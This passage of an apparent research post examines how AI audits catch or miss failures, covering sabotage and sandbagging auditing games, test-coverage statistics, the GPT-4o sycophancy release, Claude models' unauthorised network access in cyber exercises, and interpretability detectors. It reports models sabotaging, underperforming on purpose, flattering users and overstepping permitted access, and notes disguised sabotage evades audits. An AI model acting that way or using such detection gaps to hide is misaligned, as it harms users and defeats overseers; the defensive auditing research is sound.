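The automated agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost sight of them when it combined thousands of results. Suppose 21 of 2,100 conversations, or 1%, score 8 points higher than they otherwise would on a ten-point scale. The average rises by only 0.08 points, which is easy to miss among models that also misbehave in other ways. The human auditor instead read the highest-scoring conversations, where rare but blatant sabotage is easy to see.

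The choice of comparison also mattered. Even the harmless versions in this game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. Comparing average scores with those of the released Sonnet 4.5 would have exposed all three saboteurs.

The auditor's success depended on the sabotage being overt. In separate tests, the harmless models never committed blatant sabotage, so a single clear example was nearly conclusive. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

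*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used that harder kind of game. Taylor and colleagues asked a blue team to find models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A red team supplied two such models, which performed properly only if the prompt contained a secret trigger, and three harmless ones. The blue team knew what kind of flaw to look for and which tests might be affected, and they had a smaller model that they knew was harmless.

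After 160 hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and cleared Cedar, one of the two guilty ones. They then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and finished with two correct.

The red team had made the models that underperformed on purpose imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. It had also given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third harmless model was a copy of the model the blue team was using as its harmless reference, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to perform better, so it gave a 95% probability that this copy was underperforming on purpose.

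A targeted test needs a fixed measurement and a threshold as well as a named flaw. The blue team mainly tried many different prompts and looked for surprising improvements. Sixteen prompts on four or five tasks make 64 to 80 comparisons for each model, and a 5% threshold would flag three or four of them by chance. Some improvements in harmless models were also real, and different models improved with different prompts. So even though the blue team knew which flaw to look for, they could not learn from the reference model how a harmless model would normally respond.

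Deception probes came closer to a targeted test. Their scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tasks, more consistently than on any other model. But the double negatives also set off the probes, and the blue team could not be sure that the probes were detecting deception, so they gave these results little weight. As a useful check, they told each model to underperform and looked at whether its probe scores rose. The scores did not rise for Oak, the other guilty model, and the team rightly ignored that probe.

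The most useful method in the second phase was to train a model on one correct solution to a test problem and measure how much it improved. Cedar improved greatly on several tasks, and the blue team changed their verdict. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but it would probably have exposed that model too. Oak's score on the affected task later rose by about 35 percentage points. One harmless model also improved by 10 points on difficult science questions, so the method would have needed a carefully chosen threshold.

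The blue team had done much better in a practice game with simpler models. They identified one of the two flawed models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and did not flag any of the harmless ones. The two games included only ten models and one blue team, too few for Taylor and colleagues to estimate error rates reliably. But the difference between the games suggests that how much it helps to know the flaw depends heavily on how closely harmless models resemble flawed ones.

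### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference in their activations on the first few words of unrelated text was enough to reveal that subject. But red teams often train their models to hide the flaw, which may make the games harder than a real audit.

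*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, a Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed two parameters in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions.

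This experiment supplied the hypothesis, so the tools' failure was a failure to help confirm it. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that changed and the behaviour, but it rarely connected the two. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. The predictors could not run the changed prompt themselves. An auditor who could run it would be able to test the hypothesis directly and would not need these tools.

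## What a list of targeted tests misses

Coverage is the probability-weighted share of possible failures that a list of targeted tests includes. Suppose a developer's tests cover 60% of the serious failures a new model might have, and each test detects its own failure 95% of the time. The tests then catch 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of failures. An open-ended search might have a 30% chance of finding any given failure, listed or not. If the tests and the search succeed or fail independently, both miss a given failure with probability 0.43 × 0.70, or about 30%, so together they catch about 70%.

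More data increases the power of the tests but leaves their coverage unchanged. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 60% coverage:

| Units of data per test | Power | Share of all failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 80% | 48% |
| 10.8 | 95% | 57% |
| 15.8 | 99% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% |

Going from 95% power to perfect power gains three percentage points. Writing tests for another 5% of failures gains almost five.

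The combined figure of 70% assumes that the search is independent of the list. If the searchers think of the same failures as the people who wrote the tests, they might find half of the listed failures and none of the others. Their success rate would still be 30%, but the search and the tests together would catch only 58.5% of failures. If the searchers instead found three quarters of the unlisted failures and none of the listed ones, their success rate would again be 30%, but the combined figure would rise to 87%.

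### Where to spend the next ten hours

Suppose the search takes 40 hours to reach its 30%, with a constant chance of success per hour. Ten hours of searching would then find about 8.5% of failures. If the developer has no tests yet and can use those ten hours to write a test for a failure that accounts for 20% of the total probability, the test is better because it catches 19%.

Once the tests cover 60% of failures, the choice between building another test and searching is closer. The tests leave 43% of failures uncaught, and ten hours of searching find 8.5% of those, or 3.7% of all failures. A new test that takes ten hours to build must cover at least 3.9% of failures to do as well. The developer should test for the most likely failures first, and start searching when the next test would cover less than that. If some failures would do much more harm than others, the developer should weight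 them by harm.

In practice, nobody knows the search's success rate very precisely. In the hidden-objective game, the three successful teams took between 1.5 and 31 hours to find the same objective.

### What a clean result is worth

Let π be the probability of a serious failure before testing, and let *m* be the probability that the tests miss a failure if there is one. If a harmless model always passes, the probability of a failure after a clean result is

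π*m* / (π*m* + 1 − π)

With a prior of 10% and tests that catch 57% of failures, *m* is 0.43 and the result is 0.043 / 0.943, or about 4.6%. An auditor who wrongly thinks the list is complete would use *m* = 0.05 and report 0.6%, which is about eight times too low. The answer depends much more on coverage than on power:

| Coverage | Probability of a failure after a clean result, 95% power | The same with perfect power |
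|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 60% coverage, about 93% of the remaining risk comes from failures not on the list, so repeating the same tests on new data lowers it little. A second clean result lowers the probability from 4.6% to 4.3%, but an auditor who treated it as independent evidence would report 2.0%. If the second clean result comes from the open-ended search instead, the probability falls to 3.2%. To bring a 10% risk down to 1% with targeted tests alone, the developer would need 96% coverage at 95% power.

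### Three hypotheses and a gorilla

These calculations assume that having a list doesn't make anyone worse at searching. Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested this assumption in *A hypothesis is a liability*. They gave students invented data on 1,786 people, with each person's body mass index and number of steps on one day, in separate files for men and women. Plotting steps against body mass index showed a picture of a gorilla waving. One group of students had to consider three specific hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data.

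Among the students with hypotheses, 5 of 19 (26%) found the gorilla, compared with 9 of the 14 (64%) without. Yanai and Lercher describe the second group as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio (4.8, *p* = 0.034). The ratio of the two percentages is about 2.4.

The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 22 by a standard approximation. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reanalysed the counts and found them about six times more likely if hypotheses hinder discovery than if they make no difference. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that hypotheses hinder discovery rises to 86%. The comparison also leaves out students who never started or soon gave up. Such students seemed to be more common in the group with hypotheses, although the difference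 was not significant.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that no one can explore data without a hypothesis. They compare every statistical tool to a fishing net, whose design determines what it can catch. They also consider the gorilla irrelevant to a question about health, much as a gorilla-shaped cloud is irrelevant to a meteorologist. They cite an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They attribute this result to the question the radiologists were given rather than to a general blindness, since the radiologists would presumably have found the gorilla if asked to look for anything unusual.

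In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher answer that Felin and colleagues have stretched "hypothesis" to include any expectation. Yanai and Lercher use the word to mean an idea that someone sets out to test. They wanted to know whether such ideas distract people, so the distraction was deliberate. The gorilla was only a way to tell whether a student had plotted the data. Felin and colleagues reply in *Data bias* (2021) that the alternative to a blinding hypothesis is a better hypothesis.

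Felin and colleagues are right that no search is neutral. Janssen's theorem is a mathematical version of this point, since every omnibus test favours some departures over others. But this doesn't explain why the two groups of students differed. The radiologist study also supports Yanai and Lercher, because a narrow question led experts to overlook something large. And the candidate-gene studies of depression show that researchers may need to search without a hypothesis before they can form a better one.

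The experiment also suggests an easy remedy. Students could answer all three questions without plotting the data, and many did. An auditor can always take a general look at the data, whether or not the planned tests require it.

### An auditor with summaries to read

A similar effect appeared in *AuditBench*, where an AI agent investigated models with planted behaviours. In one set of runs, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent results from Petri, an automated auditing tool that had tested each model in conversations developed from 106 preset instructions. Many of these instructions were about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The agent could read summaries of the 50 conversations that Petri had scored as most concerning or bizarre.

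| | Ordinary conversation only | With Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Found the hidden concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Success over all 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The summaries helped the agent find deference, which a single exchange often fails to reveal, but made it worse at finding something it nearly always found without them. When the agent read the summaries, it probed the model about a third as often as in ordinary runs. In half of those runs, it used its probes on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.

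Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours because the contrast was large. Each row covers only four models, and the overall loss was small. Still, the drop in probing suggests how a list could harm a search. If an auditor who has read the list searches only a third as much, the 30% chance of success from the earlier example falls to about 11%, and the tests and search together catch 62% of failures instead of 70%. A developer could avoid this by giving the search to people who have not seen the test results, though they would duplicate some work.

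### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that had failed to stop the release.

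OpenAI had run many evaluations of the model, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experts had also spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one.

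OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying the related problems of mirroring and emotional reliance. But that research was not yet part of the release process. A well-known failure is therefore still uncovered if nobody runs a test for it.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting this failure. It measured approval, partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings, which OpenAI believes helped cause the problem. A sycophantic model is likely to do well on such a test, so a good result was little or no evidence against sycophancy.

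Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable measurements. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

Suppose testers feel something is off in 60% of updates with a serious failure and 20% of updates without one. Their unease then triples the estimated odds of a failure. If clean tests have lowered the probability from 10% to 4.6%, the testers' report raises it to about 12.5%, higher than before any testing. The 60% and 20% are invented, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers have been uneasy about harmless updates. A developer who kept a record of this could work out the real figures.

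OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release evaluations and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns, even when the A/B results look good. But the next surprise was also a behavior its tests didn't target. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. No drop in test scores revealed it. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

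Once someone had the hypothesis, a word count was enough to confirm it, and a second count narrowed down the cause. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in its responses as in the rest. OpenAI found that a reward used to train this personality had favoured metaphors about creatures.

### An exercise with no permitted solution

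In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of a more serious case, four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

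The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Before its release, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better than that of every earlier Claude model except one. Anthropic had tested for reckless behaviour and found some, but the tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

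Anthropic then built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and about 30% for two newer models. At 82%, two runs would have had a 97% chance of showing the problem. The earlier tests missed it because they lacked the right situation, and running them more times would probably not have helped. The 82% may overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the automated auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly thought the exercise was simulated. Anthropic also cautions against using the results to rank models precisely.

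Anthropic's search for other incidents also depended on coverage. Its first scan found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. It missed a fourth because that selection left out some relevant transcripts. Anthropic then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the scan's power, since a scan that detects only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The scan also began by selecting transcripts with signs of internet access, so its failure to find others is evidence only about misconduct that leaves such signs.

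The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a related failure in a different way. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of cyber abilities in July 2026 during which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The planned measurements concerned the agents' abilities. The institute's security team discovered the agents' actions through general network monitoring, after noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

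### Estimating what is still missing

OpenAI and Anthropic both added tests after these failures, so their lists now cover more. One might object that the gaps will eventually become small as lists grow with experience. Statisticians have a way to estimate how large the remaining gap is.

Suppose a developer has recorded 50 failures and sorted them by kind, and ten of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is the share of recorded failures that are the only one of their kind, which here is 10/50, or 20%. The reason is that if we pick one of the 50 at random and treat it as the next failure, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 49 is of the same kind.

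Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had his own simple justification, but Good forgot the details and it is now lost.

The estimate doesn't require a list of the unknown kinds or even their number, but it does require many independent observations from one fixed distribution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for *N* observations. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

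1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*N*)

For 50 failures and 95% confidence, the error bound is 74 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Guaranteeing an error of at most five points takes more than 10,000 failures. The guarantee allows for the worst case, and the typical error is much smaller. If five other kinds of failure have occurred exactly twice, the typical error is about eight or nine points, so the true share could easily be 10% or 30% instead of the estimated 20%.

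Software testers have more data because they count behaviours of the program instead of bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats testing as a search for new species, where the species can be branches of the program's code. If a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random inputs, has found no bugs so far, the chance that the next input reaches new code is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a bug. An auditor could apply the same method to conversations. If an audit of 2,100 conversations contains 42 kinds of behaviour that appear only once, the next conversation has about a 2% chance of showing something new. But the limit holds only if a failure would look like a new kind of behaviour, and sabotage disguised as an honest mistake might not.

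Counting pieces of code can also overestimate the chance of finding something new, because one input can reach several new pieces at once. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that the expected number of new pieces is therefore only an upper limit on that chance.

The remaining risk is also harder to estimate when a search follows up its own discoveries. Many modern fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and try variations on them, so later inputs do not come from the same distribution as earlier ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* shows that nobody can estimate the remaining risk directly in this case, and that the standard estimators are biased. Human auditors and AI agents also follow up leads this way.

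The answer also depends on how finely someone divides failures into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (*Blind-Spot Mass*, 2026) show this with recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. They sorted one set of 1,533 recordings into 14 kinds of situation by activity, 44 by activity and sensor tilt, and 78 when they added intensity of movement. The share of situations with too few examples rose at each step. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability fell on kinds with fewer than five examples. That figure is if anything too low, because they calculated it from observed frequencies, which give no weight to kinds that never appeared.

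The Claude incidents raise the same difficulty. Anthropic says they do not represent a new kind of misalignment, and it had already recorded "recklessness", but they were new if the kind is "recklessness in an exercise with mixed signals and no permitted solution". Coverage should be measured using the narrower kinds, because only a test with the right conditions would have caught the failure. But most of those kinds have one example or none, which makes the estimated gap large.

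### Why a new model can break the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate is most reliable for a single model in steady use, when someone reviews a random sample of its conversations and sorts the failures by a fixed rule. A new model has different training and abilities, and people use it for different tasks, so its failures come from a different distribution. The sycophantic update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the problem. Records of earlier versions could not include failures of that combination because nobody had trained it yet.

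Developers also change the distribution of failures by fixing the ones they find. Suppose 80% of failures are of known kinds and 20% are of unknown kinds, and the developer prevents three quarters of the known ones in the next model. Of every 100 failures, 20 known and 20 unknown ones remain. The next model is much safer, but the old list covers only half of its failures instead of 80%.

A developer can check the estimate against each new release. If the record predicts that 20% of the next model's failures will be of new kinds, but 15 of the first 30 are, the estimate doesn't carry over from one model to the next. Even a close match would support the estimate only for failures that someone noticed. A failure that the model hides never enters the record, so the estimate is least reliable for concealed failures.

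## Methods that look for failures nobody has listed

Researchers have tools that can suggest failures nobody thought to test for, but many of the suggestions turn out to be wrong or harmless. The tools are still useful because a short list of suggestions takes little effort to check.

A sparse autoencoder lists features, an anomaly detector picks out unusual activations, and an activation-to-text tool describes activations in words. Researchers can also compare a model before and after training. The table shows how far each method helps with the four things a searcher may not know:

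| Method | Layer | Direction | Inputs that trigger the failure | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Still unknown | Reduced to a list | Still unknown | Suggests candidates |
| Anomaly detector | Still unknown | Not needed | Picks them out of the inputs collected | Still unknown |
| Activation-to-text tool | Still unknown | Not needed | Still unknown | Suggests candidates |
| Comparison before and after training | Still unknown | Given by the difference | Still unknown | Narrowed to what training changed |

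None of these methods can find a failure that leaves no trace in the activations the researcher collects.

### Dictionaries of features

A researcher can search with a sparse autoencoder by finding the features active during the behaviour under study and working out what each one represents. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method is well suited to finding concepts nobody has specified, but that simpler methods are better at detecting or controlling a concept someone has already named.

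They base the argument on other researchers' results. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 concepts in a smaller Gemma model, and four simpler methods beat the sparse autoencoder, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. Simpler methods also did better than the sparse autoencoder at making a model write about a chosen concept.

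Peng and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders do worse at detection because their reconstructions lose some of the information in the activations. Another reason, from the theory of matched filters, is that a probe with enough labels can learn the best direction for a concept, while a feature detects the concept less well the larger its angle to that direction. At a cosine of 0.7, a test using the feature needs about twice as much data as one using the best direction.

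The positive results come from search methods like HypotheSAEs, by Movva and colleagues, which looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how much attention a news headline gets. It trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the features that best predict attention, and has a language model describe each one. The researchers then test the resulting hypotheses, such as "headlines about protests get more attention", on headlines they held out from the search. HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

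An imperfect feature does less harm in a search than in a detector. If a feature for protests is inactive on a third of the headlines about protests, a detector that relies on it will miss those headlines. In a search, the feature can still lead researchers to the right concept, which they can then test without using the feature.

HypotheSAEs searched headlines, but the evidence that dictionaries help find failures inside models is weaker. Dictionaries gave little benefit across the models in *AuditBench*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on auditing the model from the hidden-objective game, a model that exploits supposed errors in reward models. The agent's sparse autoencoder, trained only on ordinary text, had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate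 to recipes, but none for the general idea of errors in reward models. It did not reliably help the agent find the cause of those habits. A dictionary mainly learns concepts that are common in its training data, and the concept behind an unlisted failure may be rare.

Some interpretability researchers also object to dividing the field into known and unknown concepts. Sam Marks, who worked on the hidden-objective game, discussed the question online with Google DeepMind researchers after they gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where researchers can name the concept but have no data that isolate it. For example, a model might tell users what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. When the two beliefs agree, the answers are the same, so they can't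 provide labels for training a probe to tell the two apart.

Marks and others had earlier used sparse autoencoder features to stop a classifier of biographies from relying on gender, without labelled examples that separated gender from the property they wanted to predict. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the result less impressive. Another participant doubted that researchers would often lack such labelled examples if they put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

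Marks's examples suggest that having labels matters more than being able to name the concept. Without labels, a researcher can't train the probe that beats the dictionary. A member of the DeepMind team also questioned whether sparse autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that only read a model's replies. Peng and colleagues dropped the words "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title of their 2026 version, although they still say in the abstract that sparse autoencoders "may be less effective" for acting on known concepts.

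### Unusual activations

An anomaly detector needs no list of concepts. The researcher collects activations from behaviour they trust, and the detector scores each new activation by how much it differs from them. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

where μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. This is the energy detector again, with the average subtracted first.

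The score is much less sensitive than a probe for a known direction. In 4,096 dimensions with Gaussian noise, flagging 1% of normal replies requires a threshold of about 4,306. A failure has to shift the activation by about 14.5 noise units to exceed it half the time, compared with 2.3 for a matched filter. The trusted collection must be free of the failure, because the detector treats whatever the collection contains as normal.

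A bigger problem is that most unusual activations are harmless. Suppose that a million replies include 100 failures and 10,000 harmless replies that are just as unusual, perhaps because they are in a rare language or about an obscure subject. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the unusual replies and 1% of the ordinary ones:

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 90 |
| Unusual but harmless | 10,000 | 9,000 |
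| Ordinary | 989,900 | 9,899 |

About 1 alarm in 211 is a failure. A stricter threshold can remove most of a deception probe's false alarms if the signal is strong enough. Here it can remove the ordinary replies, but not the harmless unusual ones, which score as high as the failures. Even if the detector never flagged an ordinary reply, only 1 alarm in 101 would be a failure. Grouping the alarms can save a lot of work, since a reviewer can, for example, dismiss all the replies in Icelandic at once, but the reviewer may also dismiss a failure that occurred in Icelandic.

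In 2022 Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposed a way to avoid many of these harmless alarms, which he called mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector would flag an output if the model produced it for an unusual reason, rather than flagging every unusual input or activation. Christiano's standard example is a model that predicts whether a security camera will show a diamond in a vault. Normally the model predicts a diamond because the diamond is there. If it makes the same prediction because a thief has put a picture in front of the camera, the detector would flag the prediction even though it looks normal. An ordinary reply in Icelandic would cause no alarm if the model reached it in the usual way.

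The proposal requires an explanation of the model's normal behaviour that is accurate enough to show when it no longer applies. The work on circuits suggests this will be difficult, because very different circuits in GPT-2 small can perform the same task. If a detector were based on only one of them, it might raise an alarm whenever the model used another. The Mahalanobis distance can be computed without an explanation, but it measures only how unusual an activation is and doesn't identify the reason for an output.

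### Activations described in words

An anomaly detector outputs a number that the researcher must interpret, while an activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built several by training copies of language models to read activations from the original models.

The researcher runs the model under study on some text and copies an activation *v* from a middle layer. They then write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this statement true?", with a placeholder token in front of it. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher changes its own activation *h* at the placeholder to

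*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

This adds the copied direction at the same strength as the oracle's own activation, and the oracle then writes an answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions given to the model, and in others it had to classify a text or predict the words just before or after the activation.

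They then tested the oracles on models with secrets that did not appear in the text:

| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name a word the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| Name an instruction the model follows secretly | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| State facts about invented people, given only a name | About 14% | About 5% for a model without oracle training |

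The last row is for models with public weights. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

An answer with a 21% chance of being right is too unreliable to report as a finding, but it is worth testing. If a researcher tests it on new data with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a positive result is correct about 81% of the time. A second positive result from the same kind of test raises this to nearly 99%.

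Oracles have done worse on behaviour that, unlike these secrets, nobody planted. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle for Qwen3 32B about the model's reasoning. Of its answers, 49.4% were too general to be useful, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations." Others were specific but wrong. During a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, one answer was that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

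They also gave the model problems with and without an essential piece of information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They took activations from neutral phrases in its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing any information:

| Problem | Oracle said information was missing |
|---|---|
| Complete | 59% |
| Incomplete | 78% |
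| Incomplete, but with the phrase taken from the complete version | 57% |

The apparent detection in the first two rows was probably a response to the wording, because the difference disappeared when the phrases were identical. The oracle never correctly identified what was missing.

Jakkli and colleagues call this problem text inversion. The oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and bases its answer on that text. They tested for this by changing a model's earlier reasoning but not the words at the point where the activation was read. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a word that came just before that point, so the answer added nothing for someone who could already read the text.

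In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues dispute part of this negative result. They found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" by default. On one sycophancy test, accuracy was only 50% as a result, but the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" still contained a strong signal (AUROC 0.83). A badly placed threshold between "Yes" and "No" can't fully explain the negative result, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, in their sycophancy test and got at most 0.60.

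Bauer and colleagues trained better oracles, mainly by using questions that are hard to answer from the nearby text, but these oracles still often give made-up answers. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight responses agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The rule kept answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 items, that is about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. The rule can't remove an error the oracle makes consistently. For example, when Jakkli and colleagues asked their oracle which number the model was about to write, it kept answering "10" or "12" whatever the problem.

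The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly outperformed them. When the question is known and labeled data exist, a probe is therefore as accurate and takes much less compute.

The researcher's question can also cause a false lead. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without getting it from the activation. Natural language autoencoders, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, avoid this because they need no question. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, describes an activation *h* in a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

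‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require every statement in a description to be true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. These checks compare claims with the text, so nobody can use them to test claims about the model's thoughts.

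Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated false alarms for one kind of claim, that the model suspects it is being tested. They read 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of real tests. But with only 50 ordinary transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so the lower rates among those 10 sets may not reflect real suspicion.

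The rule also creates 50 chances for a false alarm in each transcript. If each description wrongly mentioned a test 1% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would flag 39% of the transcripts that should not be flagged.

The searcher still has to choose the right layer. In the hidden-objective model, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned errors in reward models, and an AI agent that used them could find the cause without training data. Descriptions from two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the general idea.

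Natural language autoencoders take about 500 tokens to write each description, so using them on every token of a long transcript is impractical. Despite this limit and the errors, Anthropic used them when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use them in future audits to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that monitoring activations directly had become more urgent because newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

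### Before and after training

If a failure appeared during training, the researcher can compare the model with an earlier version. They run both versions on the same prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences. This gives a direction without any labels.

Running both versions on the same prompts removes much of the noise, because subject and wording affect both in similar ways. If their activations have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, the difference has a tenth of the variance it would have with unrelated prompts, so the comparison needs a tenth as much data.

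The researcher still has to work out what the difference means. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. They gave an activation oracle the difference between each model and its original version, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An AI agent then used the answer to guess what the training had done. The average score was 2 out of 5, which means the agent identified the subject, such as risky finance, but did not detect that anything was wrong with the model. An earlier method that needed separate tuning for each task scored the same. Most of the models behaved normally outside their subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

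Planted changes may be unusually easy for oracles to detect. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, their oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. They suggest that training a model on one narrow behaviour may similarly add a strong, constant direction. Ordinary training, by contrast, changes many things at once, most of them intended.

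A real difference may also be harmless. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison of two language models that found the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". And subtraction removes any failure that both versions share.

### How a lead becomes a finding

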